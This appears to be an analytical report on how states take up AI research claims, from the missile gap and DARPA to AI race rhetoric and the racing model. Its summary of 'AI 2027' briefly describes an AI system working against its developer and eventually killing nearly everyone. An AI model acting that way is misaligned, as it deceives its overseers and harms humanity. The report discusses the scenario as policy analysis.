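# How States and Militaries Adopt and Redirect Ideas from AI Research

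## What a framing is and how a government takes one up

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish claims about the software their field produces. Some are capability claims, about what a system can do now or will be able to do. Others are safety claims, about how a system could cause harm or what prevents it from doing so. Governments and armed forces act on some of these claims, often changing them in the process. Officials may keep a word but change its meaning, or repeat a forecast without the conditions its author attached.

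According to Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1956 grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth, because they needed a name that would cover a diverse set of problems and appeal to a funder. Military and intelligence contracts then paid for much of the early research, until critical reviews in the United States (1966) and Britain (1973) led to cuts. Bender, a linguist and severe critic of the AI industry, calls the coinage marketing, though a friendlier reader could call it the usual way to name a new field. Either way, researchers described their work to suit the state from the beginning, so officials never had a purely scientific vocabulary to distort.

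In training, an algorithm extracts patterns from a large body of examples, and the finished model applies those patterns to new inputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ, and superintelligence would go well beyond that. In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The US Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025.

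### Framing and securitization

A framing is a way of describing an issue that selects some facts and so suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. According to Entman's *Framing* (1993), a writer or speaker frames an issue by selecting parts of it and making them salient, meaning easier for an audience to notice, understand or remember. A full frame defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, makes a moral judgment and proposes a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Journalists who used it treated certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side. Such a story could be accurate in every sentence and still omit other facts about the country, such as who owned the land.

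An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, shows how much the selection alone can affect people's choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, while the other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 percent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes by the number of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people dying, only 22 percent chose it.

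Entman cautioned that readers may not adopt a text's frame, because what they notice depends on what they already believe. He also observed, following the sociologist William Gamson, that a frame gains great power once people accept a single term for it. Anyone who then uses another term risks losing credibility or not being understood at all.

Some framings present an issue as a matter of survival. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, called this securitization and built a theory around it. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) list its three components: a referent object, the thing under threat; a securitizing actor, who declares the threat; and an audience, whom the actor has to persuade. When a defence minister tells parliament that the nation will not survive without emergency powers, the nation is the referent object, the minister is the securitizing actor, and parliament is the audience.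 The theory is about how declaring a threat, whether or not it is real, makes people tolerate the government breaking rules they would otherwise expect it to obey.

Buzan and his colleagues named three conditions that help such a move succeed, which Stritzel (2007) reproduces in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*. The speaker has to follow the grammar of security, a rhetoric of survival, priority and urgency. The speaker needs a position of authority with the audience. The alleged threat must have features that make the claim easier to accept. Massed tanks, for example, are easier to present as a threat than a slow fall in crop yields.

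What counts as success is less clear. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, compared passages of the 1998 book and found them inconsistent. In one, the definition includes emergency action and breaking free of rules. In another, it is enough that somebody argues that there is an existential threat, and in a third the audience decides. Floyd also objects that liberal democracies often respond to a declared threat with ordinary policy. Stritzel objects that one cannot always tell which audience counts, or when it has been "persuaded". Both objections matter in defence technology, where the measure is usually a budget line or a contract and the audience may be a single committee. It is simplest to use "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures, and to ask separately whether anybody acted on it.

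### Shared words and borrowed findings

Some ideas spread through alarm, and others spread because a word suits several groups at once. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors, university administrators and a wealthy patron, Annie Alexander. These people worked together well without agreeing on what the work meant. They shared objects of interest, such as the species of California's birds and mammals, which each group could use in its own way. Star and Griesemer called such a thing a boundary object. It is "plastic enough" to fit local needs and robust enough to keep a common identity across places. It is loosely structured when groups use it in common and becomes more tightly structured when one group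 works with it alone.

A word can work the same way. A laboratory, a regulator and an air force can all say they want "safety" and each define it to suit itself. But the museum's first director, Joseph Grinnell, also wrote precise rules for collecting and describing specimens, so that whatever an amateur brought in still carried the information a biologist needed. People seldom write such rules for terms that pass from AI research to a ministry, so the receiving office can adopt a word without the conditions attached to it in research.

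Officials also borrow findings, and Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven senses in which policymakers "use" research. In the problem-solving sense, research supplies knowledge that policymakers need for a pending decision, and they decide based on it. In the political sense, people who have already taken a position cite research to support it. Weiss did not consider this improper in itself, so long as they did not distort the research. In the tactical sense, an agency under pressure replies that a study is under way, which requires no findings. Weiss thought the most common use was enlightenment, in which concepts enter official thinking gradually over years until nobody remembers where they came from.

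### Five steps from a claim to an instrument

None of these theories describes the whole route an idea takes from a laboratory to a statute. The scheme below, introduced in this report, covers that route in five steps. It is a way of sorting cases, and nobody has tested it as a theory.

1. A claim with its conditions. A researcher states what a system can do, or what could go wrong with it, and gives the assumptions and the degree of confidence.
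2. A carrier. A person, organisation or text brings the idea to officials.
3. Simplification. The conditions thin out. Where officials adopt the part of the claim that suits a policy and leave the rest, this is selective uptake.
4. Redefinition. The research term stays and what it refers to changes.
5. An instrument. A law, contract, budget or doctrine gives the idea practical force.

Cases skip steps or run them out of order. Sometimes officials begin with the instrument they want and go looking for a claim.

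Simplification is the easiest step to spot, but it is also easy to attribute to the wrong people. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, Holland Michel (2023) reviewed national AI strategies for the think tank Chatham House and found a few recurring assumptions that leave little room for caveats, including that AI development is a race between states. He adds that some governments assume as a matter of policy that machine intelligence will keep growing until it reaches AGI. But several of the passages he cites contain qualifications that his summary drops. British officials wrote that it was critical to take seriously the *possibility* of AGI. A Finnish steering group did call more humanlike systems inevitable, but it wrote only that AI "may" reach human-level performance in 20 to 50 years.

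### The missile gap, 1957–61

An older case, the American estimates of Soviet missile numbers, shows all five steps, and its outcome is known because the missiles were eventually counted. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence analysts had to judge how many missiles would follow. In December they wrote that the Soviet Union would probably have up to ten prototypes ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In National Intelligence Estimate 11-5-58, of August 1958, they credited it with the technical and industrial capability to have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. This claim was explicitly about capacity, and they based it largely on what Soviet industry could manage, with little direct evidence of what its factories were making.

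Several people and groups spread the idea of a missile gap. The Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts advising President Eisenhower, delivered an alarming secret report in November 1957, and its contents reached the *Washington Post* within weeks. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, pressed the matter in Congress. In the summer of 1958, the columnist Joseph Alsop published figures that projected 500 Soviet missiles against 30 American ones in 1960, and 2,000 against 130 in 1963. Senator John F. Kennedy raised the issue in a Senate speech that August and again in his 1960 presidential campaign.

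Alsop's table omitted the "could" and gave larger numbers. The term then took on a broader meaning. The estimates had concerned one type of weapon, but in speeches the gap became one in national strength, although the United States had far more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the estimates were now based on what the Soviet Union probably would build rather than what it could build. The projected gap shrank, and Symington, who saw the change as a trick, accused the administration of manipulating intelligence.

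The government acted through its budgets. Eisenhower asked for extra defence money in early 1958, much of it for missiles and for protecting bombers. In March 1961 Kennedy, now president, asked Congress for more submarines to carry the Polaris missile and for double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based ICBM.

Meanwhile, in August 1960, the United States had recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites. By September 1961, with more photographs, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Later accounts put the number of operational Soviet ICBMs even lower, at about four, and the missile gap had in fact favoured the United States.

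### Telling repurposing from adoption, and cause from decoration

Every government shortens the claims it borrows, so a missing caveat proves little by itself. A better test is whether the policy still makes sense with the caveats restored. If it does, officials have adopted the claim in the ordinary way. If the reason for the policy disappears or now supports the opposite policy, they have repurposed the claim. With "could, if its leaders chose to" restored, the 1958 estimate supports some precautions and much more reconnaissance, but not an announcement that the country has fallen behind.

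Redefinitions should also be checked for whether they mislead. A legislator who openly defines an old word for one statute misleads nobody, but a speaker can mislead by relying on researchers' authority when discussing something those researchers did not study. Researchers also disagree, often sharply, so a government does not distort the field just by siding with one camp.

It is harder to establish whether a framing *caused* a policy. Floyd's revised test for a successful securitization is a useful minimum: somebody identifies a threat that justifies a response, the same actor or someone under instruction then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by citing that threat. But a politician can meet all three conditions while justifying a decision made long before, which is the political use of research that Weiss described. An analyst therefore also has to check whether the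 framing reached the deciding officials before they had a plan, whether it appears in their internal papers or only in their speeches, and whether the policy instrument has some detail that makes sense only if its drafters believed the claim. It also helps to ask who wanted the same policy for other reasons, and what officials did when the claim was discredited.

The missile gap is a weak explanation for the American missile build-up. The Navy had begun Polaris before Sputnik was launched, and the Air Force had its own reasons for wanting more missiles. In February 1961 Kennedy's Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that he saw no gap, and the White House quickly disowned the remark. The following month, the administration asked Congress to expand Polaris and Minuteman. The Minuteman force kept growing until it reached 1,000 missiles, years after satellite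 photographs had shown there was no gap. Talk of a gap probably made it hard for any candidate in 1960 to promise fewer missiles, but it cannot explain why the build-up continued under people who had stopped believing in the gap.

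## How ideas travel from AI researchers to governments

In the missile-gap years, a newspaper columnist and a senator did much to spread the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Ideas from AI research have reached governments through research funding, official commissions, think tanks and their staff, widely read essays, and ordinary papers and patents. People in each channel need something different from a claim, such as a delivery date or a sentence short enough to repeat, and this affects which of the claim's conditions they pass on.

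### Funding: Strategic Computing, 1983–93

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, has supported AI since the 1960s. In September 1982 Robert Kahn, the head of its computing office, proposed a large new programme in microelectronics, computer architecture and AI. He thought all three fields were ready for rapid progress, and that Japan might otherwise take the lead with its "Fifth Generation" computer project. But he would not say exactly which applications would follow, or when. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that he liked to compare such research to the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have said before they set out what they would find.

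DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted the programme too, but he had to get Congress to pay for it. When he privately raised the idea on Capitol Hill, people liked it and advised him to bring a clear, hard-hitting proposal if he wanted $600 or $700 million. Kahn's drafts did not satisfy him. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined the agency, rewrite the plan to put more emphasis on military applications. Kahn found the result inflammatory. He agreed to supply timelines, with help from experts around the country, as long as the document named no author.

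DARPA's finished plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed one application for each armed service that would "pull" the research along by requiring more than existing technology could do. Much of the work was to use expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

| Application | What DARPA described in 1983 | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Scouting trips of up to 50 km across country, at up to 60 km/h, on routes the vehicle planned itself | 20 km/h on roads and 3.5–5 km/h off them, then cancellation |
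| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | A talking assistant that would monitor the aircraft and advise on tactics | Some useful components, then cancellation |
| Battle management (Navy) | A system for a carrier group that would infer enemy intentions, simulate responses and draft the operation plan | Two expert systems that helped the Navy with planning and analysis |

According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), DARPA's schedule called for the vehicle to reach up to 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. It averaged 3 km/h over one kilometre in 1985 and reached 20 km/h in 1987. It was slow off the road, but a human driver in a pickup truck managed only 10 km/h on the same course. The vehicle completed about three-quarters of its off-road runs, though the engineers had picked routes with no obstacles too small for it to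 detect.

Public demonstrations took time away from research. Martin Marietta, the company that built the vehicle, ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, which left its staff little time to try risky methods from the universities. Contractors aimed at the next milestone, and one could not test its obstacle-avoidance program in a car park because the program worked only on roads.

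Congress had in effect funded Kahn's programme without his condition about dates. DARPA did state in the plan that the applications might change and that later funding would depend on progress. In a July 1983 draft, it had also admitted that success would depend on technological breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule. But a budget request has to name a product and a year, so officials who understood the uncertainty well obscured it with dated milestones. The universities took part in this. Kahn's office sometimes rewrote their annual budgets in terms that Congress wanted to hear, and Allen Newell, a founder of AI, boasted that the people who ran the office "were ourselves".

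Cooper and his superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, also wanted outside validation. DeLauer used DARPA's money to order a study from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg chaired the study, and a DARPA programme manager served as secretary. The study was meant partly to win support within the department for a programme that Cooper and DeLauer already favoured, which is what Weiss meant by the political use of research. It also had to address military uses, because Kahn's first proposal had said little about them.

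DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme by 1993. Some computer scientists protested against the programme's military aims. Its speech-recognition research met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, but it never produced general machine intelligence. DARPA quietly turned to high-performance computing, and Congress did not ask for an accounting. Roland and Shiman suspect the programme was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", but they also think it probably spent its money more effectively than most government research.

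### Commissions: the National Security Commission on AI, 2018–21

Researchers who sit on a commission can write its recommendations themselves. In August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The commission's mandate included the ethics of military AI and the implications for international law, according to *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

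Members of Congress nominated 12 of NSCAI's 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one, according to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. NSCAI's *Final Report* also lists Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, and career researchers such as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

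Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise protests at Google against a Pentagon drone-imagery project, called the commission "extraordinarily conflicted" and said its work could bring hundreds of millions of dollars to big technology companies. Horvitz had faced a more general question about corporate bias in March 2021, when the final report came out. According to Defense One (2021), he said that the commission had consulted academics and civil society groups, and that he had abstained from its recommendations on relations with the private sector. That answers only part of Whittaker's complaint, since almost any plan for more AI in government also means more business for cloud computing companies. University researchers also stood to gain from the commission's call for significant new research investment. The Computing Research Association, which represents many of them, publicised that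 call in *Artificial Intelligence Is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021).

Lawmakers put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence act for 2021, a former commission spokesperson told The Batch for *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. That act became law two months before the commission's final report came out, so these recommendations must have come from its earlier papers. They included tests of recruits' computational thinking, training for human resources departments and money for non-defence AI research. Two House members, Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, secured nearly a dozen more in the committee stage of the next year's bill, as reported in Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. Congress also ordered the Pentagon to report what it was doing about the recommendations and spending on them, according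 to AGORA's entry on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*.

The commission's expensive proposals did worse. Congress did not found the proposed Digital Service Academy, and federal spending on non-defence AI research stayed far below the $32 billion a year that the commission had proposed for 2026.

Conditions get lost here because legislators put recommendations into a bill one at a time. Each recommendation needs a sponsor and a place in the text, and a caveat that applies to the whole report has neither. For example, the commission said that a commander had to authorise any use of autonomous weapons and that the use had to comply with international law. It also warned on the first page of its summary that the AI race is not like the space race. A drafter who wants to create a training course for personnel managers has no reason to include those conditions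 or that warning.

*Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security Clear Key Committee* notes that Langevin and Stefanik had also worked to establish the commission. To some extent, then, they had sought arguments for a policy they already wanted. But a wish to look tough on China would not explain testing recruits for computational thinking, and details like that suggest that the drafters used the commission's advice as well as citing it.

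The annual US National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is still an important route into law for ideas about AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) identifies nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. Many are meant to speed up adoption, and others require standards for how the Pentagon uses AI.

### Think tanks, fellowships and testimony

One of the commissioners, Jason Matheny, has worked in several of these channels. After directing the research agency of the US intelligence services, he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 and in 2022 became president of RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Open Philanthropy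 gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. It also funded the Horizon fellowships, which placed technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies and paid many of their salaries.

Politico's October 2023 report on these placements set off a dispute. Many people in the network had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation and often ranks AI catastrophe among the most urgent problems. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of superintelligence spreads because this movement has given it money and access to power, not because experts broadly agree. He cites Matheny's remark that effective altruists can "pick low-hanging fruit within government positions". Horizon replied that its funders had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked, and that it did not tell fellows what to think.

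The placements prove access, but O'Sullivan claims more than that. RAND staff helped with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, as Politico also reported, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Other donors fund other ideas. The Center for a New American Security takes money from defence contractors and technology companies, and Schmidt financed a private successor to his commission, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hired much of the commission's staff. Staff in a congressional office cover many subjects and often have time to read only a page or two on each. Whoever writes those pages can decide which uncertainties to mention, and a fellow who shares a funder's priorities may make that choice without any instruction from the funder.

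Witnesses at hearings face even tighter limits, usually five minutes for an opening statement and then whatever the members ask. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written in a 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read the sentence back to him and suggested that he might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which turned a claim about extinction into one about unemployment. Altman answered the question about jobs without correcting him. Later in the hearing, another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear.

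### Essays that officials read for themselves

An essay can reach a senior politician without passing through any staff. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness", an essay of about 165 pages. He based his forecast on computing power for the largest models, which was roughly tripling each year, and on better algorithms, which were adding a similar gain. He also included gains from what he called "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, for instance by giving it tools. If all of this continued, he wrote, there would be another jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which made AGI by then "strikingly plausible". He argued that AI systems could then automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence.

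He acknowledged that his forecast had large error bars, that developers might run short of training data, and that nobody yet knew how to control systems much smarter than people. He wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China partly so that it could give up some of its lead to solve that control problem. He had a stake in the forecast, having just founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

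Aschenbrenner's best-known reader in political circles, Ivanka Trump, held no office. In September 2024 she recommended his essay on social media, telling her followers that it predicted AGI by 2027 and superintelligence shortly afterwards. She mentioned risks in general terms but omitted the essay's qualifier "plausible". Two months later a congressional advisory commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Aschenbrenner had also expected the government to take charge of such a project, but the resemblance alone does not establish that the commissioners got the idea from him.

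"AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story. An American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models, and in 2027 the company finds signs that its newest system is working against it. The story has two endings. In one, the company and the government press on for fear of China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and go back to models whose reasoning people can check. Humanity survives, but a handful of people end up with enormous power. The five writers recommended neither ending. They considered 2027 a likely year, though the midpoints of their forecasts were later.

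In an interview published by the *New York Times* on 21 May 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, a reference to *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Characters in the paper's disastrous ending reason the same way, but his answer did not mention where that reasoning leads them. He showed some unease elsewhere in the interview, when he hoped that the Pope would provide moral leadership on AI that the government could not.

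"AI 2027" cannot be the source of Vance's position on AI, because he stated that position two months before it was published. In Paris in February 2025, he told other governments that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, write that Vance's close ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped make such risks central to American policy. They give no evidence for this, and Andreessen has publicly ridiculed the idea that AI will kill everyone.

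Their review is more useful on how readers lose sight of an author's conditions. They use the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" for what happens when an author writes that certain dangers follow if a technology arrives, and readers start to treat its arrival as settled. This happens easily with a long essay, because readers remember the plot and the date better than the assumptions. A very short text can lack such details from the start. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated to the European Parliament a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She left nothing out, but the statement gave no date, probability or mechanism.

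### Papers and patents

Most AI research reaches the state through commercial products rather than through advisers or essays. Researchers publish a method, companies build on it, and agencies buy the product. *Computer-Vision Research Powers Surveillance Technology* (Kalluri et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, traces part of this route for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Kalluri and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference over three decades and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They hand-coded a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents for the kind of data each technology extracts. In that sample, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents dealt with data about people, and most of each group dealt specifically with human bodies or body parts such as faces. They then searched the full collection for words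 that indicate surveillance and found that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, though part of that rise must reflect the growth of the conference.

These figures measure potential use. Physiotherapists, animators and police forces can all use software that tracks bodies, and a patent that cites a paper does not prove that any agency bought the invention.

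Kalluri and colleagues also found that many documents described methods for detecting or tracking "objects", and only an example, a picture or the choice of dataset revealed that the objects included people. They call this obfuscation, but researchers may use "object detection" simply because it is the field's general term for finding cars, dogs and pedestrians alike, without wishing to hide anything. Either way, researchers writing about objects have no reason to discuss consent or wrongful identification, so an agency that applies their method to a crowd will find no caveats about these issues.

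## How a warning about racing became a case for speed

In 2013 three researchers published a technical report about what happens when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. They concluded that competition pushes teams to skimp on safety, which makes the winner more likely to cause a disaster. American officials now often talk about an AI race, and most cite it as a reason to develop AI faster.

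### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

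How hard the teams compete depends on their enmity, e. Every team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The weaker team gets nothing from its rival's success, so it loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 0.5. To stay ahead, the stronger team must keep its safety level no higher than 0.3, and at that level it wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

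With half the enmity, the stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win. Its score is then 0.2, and the weaker team could beat it only by cutting its own safety below 0.3. Winning that way would be worth less than 0.3 to the weaker team, while letting the stronger team win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the weaker team holds back. The chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead, Δ, divided by the enmity.

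If teams instead know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain, εse/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

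| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster | The same for larger μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everybody's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

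With μ set to 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everybody's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely. So does adding teams, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between groups, sharing technology and merging projects.

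Armstrong and colleagues derived all this by assuming that the first AI would be transformative and that caution slows development, and they had no data on real teams. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence of how people behave in such a contest. In its race game, players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. But nobody playing the game could cause a real disaster.

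A reader who accepts the whole model can still use it to argue for speed, because the leader's safety increases with its lead. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead for safety follows the same reasoning. But teams in the model cannot change their capability, and in practice the gap may stay the same if both sides invest more. A larger lead also improves safety only if the leader uses it to be more cautious.

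Two other ways to reach the opposite conclusion change the model's inputs. One is to raise the enmity. Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. Read as a ranking of how bad the outcomes are, this puts enmity (e) above 1. Armstrong and colleagues left such values out of their model because they would mean preferring an AI disaster to a rival's triumph. The other way is to deny that a disaster can happen, in which case precautions only cause delay.

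### The race in American policy, 2018–2026

American officials began to worry about an AI race in 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies then used that worry. It is a critical account, based on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and a leading critic of talk about an AI race. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

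A senior National Security Council official used the same comparison in a leaked memo, writing that "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project" had put China on a path to getting there first. The passage, quoted in a survey by the Oxford research group GovAI (2019), does not mention any danger from the race itself. Neither does Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to senators that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if they restricted facial recognition.

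In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI called for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, partly because of China. But it also recognised the danger of racing. It rejected the comparison with the space race and wanted Washington to seek commitments from China and Russia that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

In public, President Biden warned about AI while calling for America to lead its development. His farewell address of January 2025, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, said that AI "could spawn new threats" without safeguards, and also that America and not China must lead. His officials were blunter in private. They told Axios reporters that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Transformer reports that some of them had come to believe AGI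 was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Their main tool was restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022.

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". The White House opened it by declaring that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compared this to the space race, a comparison the commission had warned against. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes the plan as calling for cutting red tape and removing barriers to innovation. The plan also recommended research on controlling AI systems and tests of frontier models for national-security risks. Its drafters therefore did think about dangerous AI, but the plan does not include the idea that racing makes AI more dangerous.

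In the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed the danger of racing directly, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did weigh one risk against the other, but he gave no estimate of either.

By September 2026 some of the executives who had promoted the race wanted to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued in 2024 that democracies should scale up quickly and keep key chips from their rivals, but now published an essay calling for a deliberately slower pace. Altman, who in May 2025 had asked senators for regulation "that does not slow us down", endorsed it. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*). He granted that the authorities could put up guardrails, but said that "negative forces"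 were exaggerating the risks. Days earlier a reporter had asked whether he worried that AI could wipe out humanity. He said he did not, but feared that the United States would be in a very bad position if it lost the race, according to *Trump respinge scenariul extincției provocate de AI*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. He put the US lead over China at about a year.

Trump also cited that lead as a reason not to work with China. After meeting President Xi Jinping that month, he said that a country in front does not open itself up to others, as quoted in Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*. He also told a White House audience that the race would have only a winner and a loser, according to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026). His government's policy was less absolute, as it had just agreed with Beijing to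 set up a channel for discussing AI incidents.

In November he mentioned the danger again. He told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He then ruled out "any form of globalist regulation", and so rejected an agreement between rivals, the remedy that follows most naturally from the racing model.

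The Biden and Trump administrations used the race to justify opposite policies on chips. Biden's officials treated AGI as the goal and withheld hardware from China. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". If the goal is market share rather than a scientific achievement, selling chips makes sense. Companies divided in the same way. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls and Nvidia called them misguided, both in the name of American leadership. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Action Plan, and cited the rivalry even to argue for looser copyright rules on training data.

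The belief that America is in an AI race with China can support both a policy and its reverse, so it cannot by itself explain either. But it seems to have made it harder to argue for going slowly. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on safety testing warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

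### Whether it is a race

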